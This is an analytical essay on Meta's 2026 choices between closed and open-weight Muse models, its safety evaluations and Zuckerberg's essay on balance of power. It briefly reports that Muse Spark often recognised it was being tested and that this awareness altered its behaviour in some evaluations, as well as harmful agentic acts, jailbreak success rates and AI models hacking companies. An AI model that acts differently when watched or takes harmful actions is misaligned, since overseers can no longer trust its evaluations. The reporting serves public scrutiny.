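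Chemical and biological risks make an open release even harder to approve. BioTIER is a set of questions that touch on biological weapons. Meta's example of an acceptable result on it is at least 80% safe answers under ordinary questioning and 40% under a typical range of attacks. Those figures make sense for a hosted model, but Meta sets none for how well an open model's refusals must withstand retraining.

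### What Meta found when it tested the models

Meta tested the first Muse Spark before and after adding safeguards. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the unprotected model "high risk" in chemistry and biology, because Meta could not rule out that it would materially help someone carry out one of the report's scenarios. The report rated the risks from cybersecurity and loss of control as moderate or lower. Meta protected the deployed system with refusals, detection of people who persist in asking for dangerous help, and long-term monitoring of suspicious users. The deployed system refused 98% of the BioTIER prompts, compared with 75.4% for GPT-5.4. Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable for release in Meta AI.

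Automated attacks over several turns of conversation got prohibited content out of Muse Spark in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. The outside evaluator Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta investigated and found evidence that this awareness had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities or the launch decision.

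Muse Spark 1.1 was much better at hacking than the earlier version and much harder to misuse. The table gives results for both versions from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026).

| Test | Result shown | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Solved at first attempt | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| CyberGym (flaws in real software) | Solved at first attempt | 43.5% | 59.0% |
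| CyScenarioBench (complex attacks) | Solved at first attempt | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| BioTIER (biological weapons) | Refusals | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| StrongREJECT v2 (jailbreaks) | Successful attacks | 25.2% | 0.5% |
| Agentic Misalignment (harmful acts by the model) | Rate | 47.7% | 1.1% |

Before safeguards, Muse Spark 1.1 remained high-risk in chemistry and biology, and Meta could no longer rule out a high rating in cybersecurity. Loss of control stayed at moderate or lower. The cybersecurity finding looks precautionary, because the model solved nearly all the puzzles but almost none of the complex attacks, on which GPT-5.5 succeeded 26% of the time. But elsewhere in the report, Meta says the model had "demonstrated" capabilities at the high level.

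Meta based its estimate of residual risk mainly on the API, which gives outsiders more freedom than the Meta AI app and so should be the worst case among its products. It tested the model without guardrails, a variant that had never learned to refuse, and the complete system with safeguards. Attackers using chat prompts for cyber misuse succeeded 2.8% of the time, compared with 39.1% for GPT-5.5 and 42.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. From these results, the refusals in biology and chemistry, and the monitoring of accounts, Meta concluded that the remaining risk was moderate or lower in all three domains. Outsiders cannot fully check that conclusion because Meta withheld details of its safeguards to avoid weakening them.

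The conclusion applies to a model on Meta's servers. Meta does not rate the risk of publishing the weights in either report's summary of its release decision.

### Was it safety, revenue or competition?

Safety does not seem to have decided Meta's choice to keep Muse Spark's weights private. Meta did not cite a risk finding as its reason in either launch post, in the post about its new rules or in its July announcement to developers. If it had assessed the model as a download and found the risk too high, we would expect it to have told the developers who were asking for the weights. Instead, it used its test results to explain why it was safe to offer the model as a service. The reports of a closed model also began nine months before the launch, when there was no finished Muse Spark to test. And Meta hoped to open "future versions", which would presumably be more capable, though better safeguards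 or smaller models could make that consistent with a concern for safety.

There is still a good case that safety concerns alone would have prevented an open release. Muse Spark reached the high level in biology and chemistry, and its refusals accounted for much of the reduction in risk. Meta had also filtered dangerous material out of the training data, a safeguard that, unlike refusals, stays with the weights, but the model apparently reached the high level despite it. Under the new rules, Meta would have needed evidence that an attacker could not remove the protections by retraining the model.

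However, models that anyone could download already posed some of this danger. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on tests of the main obstacles to building such weapons. The best of the three scored 56.3 to Muse Spark's 50.0 on biological threats, tied with it at 92.0 on carrying out an operation, and trailed it by 53.3 to 66.7 on chemical threats. Publishing Muse Spark might therefore have added little to what an attacker could do, but under the "substantially contribute" standard, that would not excuse publishing it.

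The revenue explanation fits Meta's decision to start selling access three months after the launch, and it matches Bloomberg's account of the plan. In 2024 Zuckerberg had argued that Meta could release its models openly because it didn't sell access to them, but from July 2026 it did. Meta's low prices are also consistent with this explanation, since they fit a company trying to win customers in a new market. Even those prices depend on the model being closed. If anyone could download Muse Spark, hosting companies could sell it without having paid to develop it, and Meta would struggle to charge more than the cost of running it. API revenue explains less about April, when Meta had nothing on sale to the public and used the model mainly in its own apps. At that point the model's commercial value lay in giving Meta a better assistant than its rivals had.

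If Meta feared helping competitors, we would expect it to close its strongest model and be more relaxed about weaker ones. The competitor usually cited is DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose chatbot unsettled American companies in early 2025. Siegler thought DeepSeek might have distilled Llama into something better than Llama, and The Next Web (2026) gave competitors' use of Llama as one reason Meta turned to a closed model, along with the need to offset its spending on AI. The Llama 2 licence had forbidden this kind of use, but Meta had little means of enforcing the ban on copies it didn't control. If the report about Avocado is right, Meta also knew the value of distillation from its own use of other companies' open models.

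Closing the weights only partly protects Meta from rivals, who can still pay to collect the model's answers and train on them. But it lets Meta limit or cut off customers who do this, and it keeps the model's design private. When Zuckerberg told investors in July 2025 that he was worried about competitors, he was talking about very large models. Meta described Muse Spark as small, so his argument didn't obviously apply to it. Meta later decided to open Muse Glimmer, a series of smaller models that Fortune says Meta distilled from Muse Spark. That decision fits the competitive explanation well, but a company worried about safety or revenue might have done the same.

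Revenue is the reason with the most direct support, since Bloomberg reported the intention in advance and Meta then acted on it. Competition is hard to separate from revenue, because Meta also loses a potential customer when a rival can use its model for free. Safety may well have been a sufficient reason to withhold these weights, but there is no public evidence that it was why Meta withheld them.

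## The August 2026 essay and the return of some open models

On August 10, 2026, Zuckerberg signed Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay about ten times as long as the memo. The same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, the first Muse model whose weights anyone could download. Zuckerberg had made points similar to the essay's in The Wall Street Journal in July, and Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) described the essay as part of a coordinated media blitz.

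### Safety as a balance of power

Zuckerberg argues that because people disagree about how to live, any single superintelligence would have to put some people's values ahead of others' and so could not be benevolent to everyone. He therefore rejects what he calls the conventional view of alignment (making an AI system pursue the right goals), in which developers can perfect one safe system if they take enough time. He would rather give as many people and businesses as possible their own AI agents, which would "check and compete with each other" as people and companies do in the economy. Several leading labs whose models had different values would provide a further check.

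The essay argues that an agent should share its user's goals, not its maker's. Zuckerberg complains about a leading model that refused to help draft a letter to school parents on the grounds that standardized testing is unethical. He still allows for "important legal and safety boundaries", and Meta would have to set at least some of these for an agent that runs on its servers. So he is asking only for fewer central limits, which is closer to Altman's position of wide freedom within bounds chosen by society than the essay's tone suggests.

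Zuckerberg argues that people won't trust an agent with sensitive tasks if it acts against them, so once billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". But billions of people also use social media feeds, which Altman gave as an example of AI that works against its users' long-term preferences. An agent that faithfully serves its user will also serve a malicious one, and safety then depends on whether other people's agents can stop it.

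Zuckerberg himself raises the hardest case for his theory. An AI system that improved its own efficiency might get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of computing power, and could outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's hardware. He hopes that several labs would reach this point at about the same time. He also wants Meta, other labs and cloud companies to build enough capacity to keep up with self-improving systems while reserving "the significant majority" of it for people's own goals. The balance would then depend on a few very large companies keeping that promise. A Tencent Technology commentary, carried in Huxiu's *扎克伯格发长文定义Meta的AI路线图* (2026), raised the similar problem that personal superintelligence could produce a more centralised platform because it needs infrastructure with large economies of scale.

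He also discusses how people will earn a living, which he had ignored in the memo. He predicts that employment will grow over time. He argues that computing power will always be finite, so it will make more sense to use it to invent valuable things than to automate existing jobs. But he plans to auction extra computing power, and an employer who can replace a salary with a smaller computing bill might well outbid an inventor whose idea may fail.

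### Lawyers, hackers and biological weapons

Zuckerberg supports his theory with thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, he argues, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side can often afford better representation. This is plausible, partly because courts have judges, rules and appeals, so the lawyers aren't the only check on each other. But he also assumes the lawyers are equally good. Meta plans to offer free versions and charge for more computing power, so a rich litigant could still buy more of it for their case.

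Zuckerberg makes the same argument about cybersecurity. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, defenders would use it to find and repair flaws everywhere. He mentions that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, had recently relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities during a security incident. The argument has some basis, since a single repair can protect every computer that installs it, but repairs take time and many old systems never receive them. Zuckerberg partly accepts this, writing that his claim will be "definitively true" once most of the world's code is verifiably secure. He proposes that, in the meantime, labs give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it can fix critical systems early.

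He offers no thought experiment about biology, and it is hard to construct one that reaches the same conclusion. If everyone had a superintelligent biologist, many people would use it to look for treatments, but it might take only one person to release a dangerous pathogen. Everyone else would then have to detect the pathogen and design, test, manufacture and administer a vaccine. AI could greatly speed up the design, but the other steps could still take months. Dwarkesh Patel raised essentially this difficulty in 2024, and Zuckerberg conceded that he did not know whether everything followed the pattern of software.

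He bases his argument about biology on the historical record instead. Bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades, he writes, but this has rarely become a significant issue, perhaps because it is less profitable than cybercrime. If harmful examples begin to emerge, "then we should adjust our strategy". He wants labs to keep reducing the risk in their models, but puts more weight on governments controlling physical materials and approving new treatments faster.

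The record is some evidence that few people want to do this, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if many more people had the skill. Meta had rated Muse Spark high-risk in this area before adding safeguards. Waiting for examples is also a poor plan because the first could be an epidemic, especially with open weights, which Meta cannot take back. Controlling materials is a better idea because a downloaded model cannot supply them, but that is an ordinary restriction on access and has little to do with a balance of power among individuals.

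Zuckerberg writes that defenders in every field "must always have a greater balance of power and resources" than attackers, including more computing power and sometimes more advanced models. A developer can give defenders this advantage more easily with a hosted model, because it can offer the model to trusted defenders first and to everyone else with filters.

The thought experiments compare a world in which one person has the technology with a world in which everybody does. They leave out the middle course available in August 2026, when several competing companies were selling filtered access to hosted models. Such access can give a hospital's security team a good tool without giving an attacker an unfiltered one. The examples are therefore a good argument for wide access, but to argue for open weights, Zuckerberg also needs the premise that companies cannot be trusted to control access.

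### What changed since the memo

In the memo, Zuckerberg cited safety only as a reason to be careful about open source. In the 2026 essay, he says open source helps prevent centralisation, which he calls bad "for both safety and the economy". He acknowledges that releasing capable models carries risks, but says the most dangerous scenario would be "leading AI labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves", whatever safety reasons they gave. He told Axios he was "more worried about centralization than I am about any of the specific risks" that others discuss.

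Zuckerberg writes that Meta "will resume releasing some open source models soon", but he gives no criteria for choosing them. This is a much smaller promise than his argument that secrecy at the frontier is the greatest danger would lead one to expect. He explains the timing by saying that Meta Superintelligence Labs is now "up and running", and doesn't mention any safety problem that Meta had since solved.

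### From Muse Glimmer to Muse Spark Open

Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and can run on a personal computer. According to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*, Meta published it under Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence that lets anyone use, modify and sell the work. This licence is far less restrictive than Llama's. Meta also promised to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

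Before releasing the promised weights, Meta released the stronger Muse Spark 1.3. The Next Web reported in *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta had not decided whether to open that model. On October 12, Meta launched its most capable model, Muse Wonder, as a closed model. It released the promised weights three days later under the name Muse Spark Open.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion, or about 5%, are active for each token. The model therefore needs a great deal of memory but less computation than its size suggests. Meta demonstrated it on two Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, which are expensive for a home but well within the reach of a small company. In July 2025, Zuckerberg had told investors that some models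 were becoming too large for most outsiders to use.

In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) concluded that Muse Spark Open was very probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, which had lowered its score by one point on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The image file attached to Meta's announcement supports this, since its name includes "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights". Meta had therefore taken about nine weeks to keep its promise, and by then it was selling better models. M.G. Siegler had predicted this arrangement in July 2025.

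*Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) is an apt headline, because Meta wrote a new licence instead of using the Apache licence again. Meta said the "limited commercial terms" of this Muse Model License would let many developers use the model for free. By Lambert's account, a company that makes more than $20 million a month across its entire business needs a separate agreement to deploy the model in a product. Others must display the words "Built with Muse" and follow an acceptable use policy. The licence allows internal research and applications.

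The old Llama limit of 700 million monthly users affected only a few technology giants, whereas a limit of $20 million a month would cover many ordinary large businesses. Lambert explains that other developers of open models use revenue limits to get a share of the income when companies resell access. A similar limit would reduce the revenue Meta risks losing to hosting companies when it publishes weights.

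Lambert adds that the licence's terms extend to the model's output, which leaves it legally unclear whether developers can train other models on that output. This is hard to reconcile with the essay, in which Zuckerberg defends distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Lambert expects many developers to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

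European law may also have motivated the release. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, linked it to the EU's AI Act, which exempts truly open source models from some documentation duties. Kitson notes that the exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risks. A licence with a revenue limit might not qualify either, so the exemption probably had little influence.

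### Muse Wonder and the warning about hoarded models

People can use Muse Wonder but cannot download it. Meta offered it from the first day through its paid interface and Muse Code, a programming tool (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). Only Muse Code subscribers could use a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. Meta said subscribers would also get Muse Wonder first in its Muse app, and that it would later use the model to develop specialised models for everybody. Lambert placed the two models just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and roughly level with the best from OpenAI and Google.

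Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that Wang planned to keep some of the largest new models proprietary. In October, Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology for security and performance reasons, according to Kitson's summary of a Bloomberg report. The security reason fits Meta's rules, which set a harder test for open weights. The performance reason is puzzling, because publishing a model's weights does not make the model perform worse. Wang may have meant Meta's lead over its rivals. In the essay, Zuckerberg writes that competitors copy innovations within months, and that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable".

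Meta did not literally do what Zuckerberg had warned against in August. He was writing about labs that keep powerful models for themselves, and Meta sells access to Muse Wonder. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to closed models too, so on that reading the warning is no reason to prefer open weights to a paid service. If he was also worried about companies controlling who may use powerful AI and on what terms, the warning applies to Muse Wonder, because Meta sets its price and limits, decides who gets it first, and can withdraw it.

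Size alone doesn't determine which models Meta opens. On November 9, it released Muse Ember, which it calls its smallest and most efficient model, without open weights. According to TrustList's *Muse Ember*, Meta trained it with the help of Muse Wonder Full and charges 10 cents per million input tokens for prompts of ordinary length. It scored 36 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 37 for the much more expensive Muse Spark 1.3. Meta may have withheld the weights because such a cheap, capable model would be very useful to a rival.

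### How an open Muse Spark passed review

Meta had released the hosted Muse Spark 1.1 in July only after safeguards lowered its chemical and biological risk from high. Some of those safeguards, such as account monitoring, exist only on Meta's servers. Muse Spark Open appears to come from a later version of the same model, yet Meta announced that it "met the thresholds our framework requires for release".

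Meta's explanation was additional safety training. In a model card passage quoted by Lambert, Meta says this training makes the model more robust against misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails". It recommends that developers add their own guardrails. The training should help against someone who types dangerous requests into an unfiltered copy, but it may help much less against someone who retrains the copy to stop refusing. That person would also be unlikely to add guardrails. In its announcement, Meta recommends software for further tuning, which is normal for a company trying to attract developers. Retraining a model of this size takes a lot of computing power, which would deter most amateurs but not a well-funded group.

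Meta said it had assessed the release under its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. As recently as July, it cited the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, under which it retrains a model meant for open release and then tests it. If Meta kept that test, Muse Spark Open could have passed because retraining restored too little dangerous ability to matter. Closer testing might have shown that the earlier high rating was too cautious. Or Meta might have decided that the model added little to what attackers could already get from stronger Chinese open models. That last reason would be the most worrying, because every developer could use it to excuse the next release, and it would be hard to reconcile with the "substantially contribute" standard that Meta adopted in April.

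In its announcement, Meta gave no reason that would distinguish between these possibilities. It referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon". A late report does limited harm when a model is hosted, since the company can still correct a mistake that outsiders find. Outsiders need to see the evidence before an open-weight release because the company can't correct copies that people have already downloaded.

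### The board's new power

Zuckerberg writes in the essay that neither he nor anyone else should be the "sole decision-maker on how superintelligence is deployed". Meta is therefore letting its independent directors approve the safety standards for new models and check each release against them. Under the April framework, the Chief AI Officer, who runs the lab that builds the models, had to approve deployment. The new arrangement adds reviewers from outside that lab.

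How much the board constrains Zuckerberg is less certain. He does not say whether the directors can block a release that they think breaks the criteria, or whether Meta will publish their findings. He also acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled, so the directors ultimately depend on his votes. Because the board's power concerns safety, it could have reason to object to an open release. But nothing in the proposal lets it ask whether Meta has kept a model closed without a good reason, although Zuckerberg considers hoarding the greater danger. Meta did not mention the board when it announced Muse Spark Open.

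He encouraged other labs to adopt similar structures but did not urge them to slow down together. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reported that in mid-September he said it was up to each AI company to ensure that its own technology was safe. Two weeks later, after a lunch with President Trump and the heads of other technology companies, he announced joint commitments to internal risk assessments and outside audits, calling them a beginning. The companies' leaders would have to review the auditors' reports, according to B.T.'s *Zuckerberg om AI-sikkerhed* (2026).

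### Control, competition and China

The essay drew objections from people who want AI development to stop and from people who want more open models. Chan and Ortutay (2026) interviewed one of each in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI safety nonprofit Future of Life Institute, pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including one of Meta's, hacked other companies. He asked why Meta thinks that it, or anyone, could control something far more capable, and called for governments to pause advanced AI development.

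Zuckerberg answers in the essay that no one should rely on controlling a single system, because many systems will restrain each other. This doesn't fully meet the objection, because his agents can balance one another on people's behalf only if each reliably does what its user wants. If developers cannot yet ensure that, giving agents to more people will also spread the failures more widely. He also says that labs should watch self-improving systems carefully and coordinate if they see signs of harmful behaviour, but this assumes that the signs will be visible in time.

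Matt Lane, of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, agreed with Zuckerberg about open source. Lane argued that people need shared access to AI to protect systems such as voting and public benefits from AI-assisted hacking. But he said that if everyone used AI designed by Meta, even fully open AI, only Meta would benefit, so he wanted open models with support from outside such companies. Lane's objection is a serious problem for Zuckerberg's theory as well as a complaint about his motives. A billion agents built on the same model may share the same blind spots, and an attack that works on one could work on all of them, so they would be a poor check on each other however many people owned them.

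Most commentators explained the return to open models in commercial terms. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) presented it as a new attempt to fix a struggling strategy. Constellation Research thought Meta had noticed that running AI was becoming more expensive and that businesses wanted control over their models. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* emphasised pressure from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

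Zuckerberg's own words support the explanation based on Chinese competition. He writes that American open source models should be "the best globally" and asks the government to loosen restrictions on training data and distillation so that they can compete. But he opposes banning foreign open models, which he says would leave people with worse AI and centralise it further. In Lambert's comparison, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one if Muse Spark Open and Beam, from the American start-up Reflection, were excluded. Even Muse Spark Open ranked behind two Chinese models released that summer, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

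Competition with China gives Meta a reason to publish a strong model, but not its strongest, because a model only has to beat other open models to win over developers who want open weights. Publishing the weights does not keep American technology from Chinese companies, which can download them like anyone else. According to Kitson, Wang expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes its adoption abroad.
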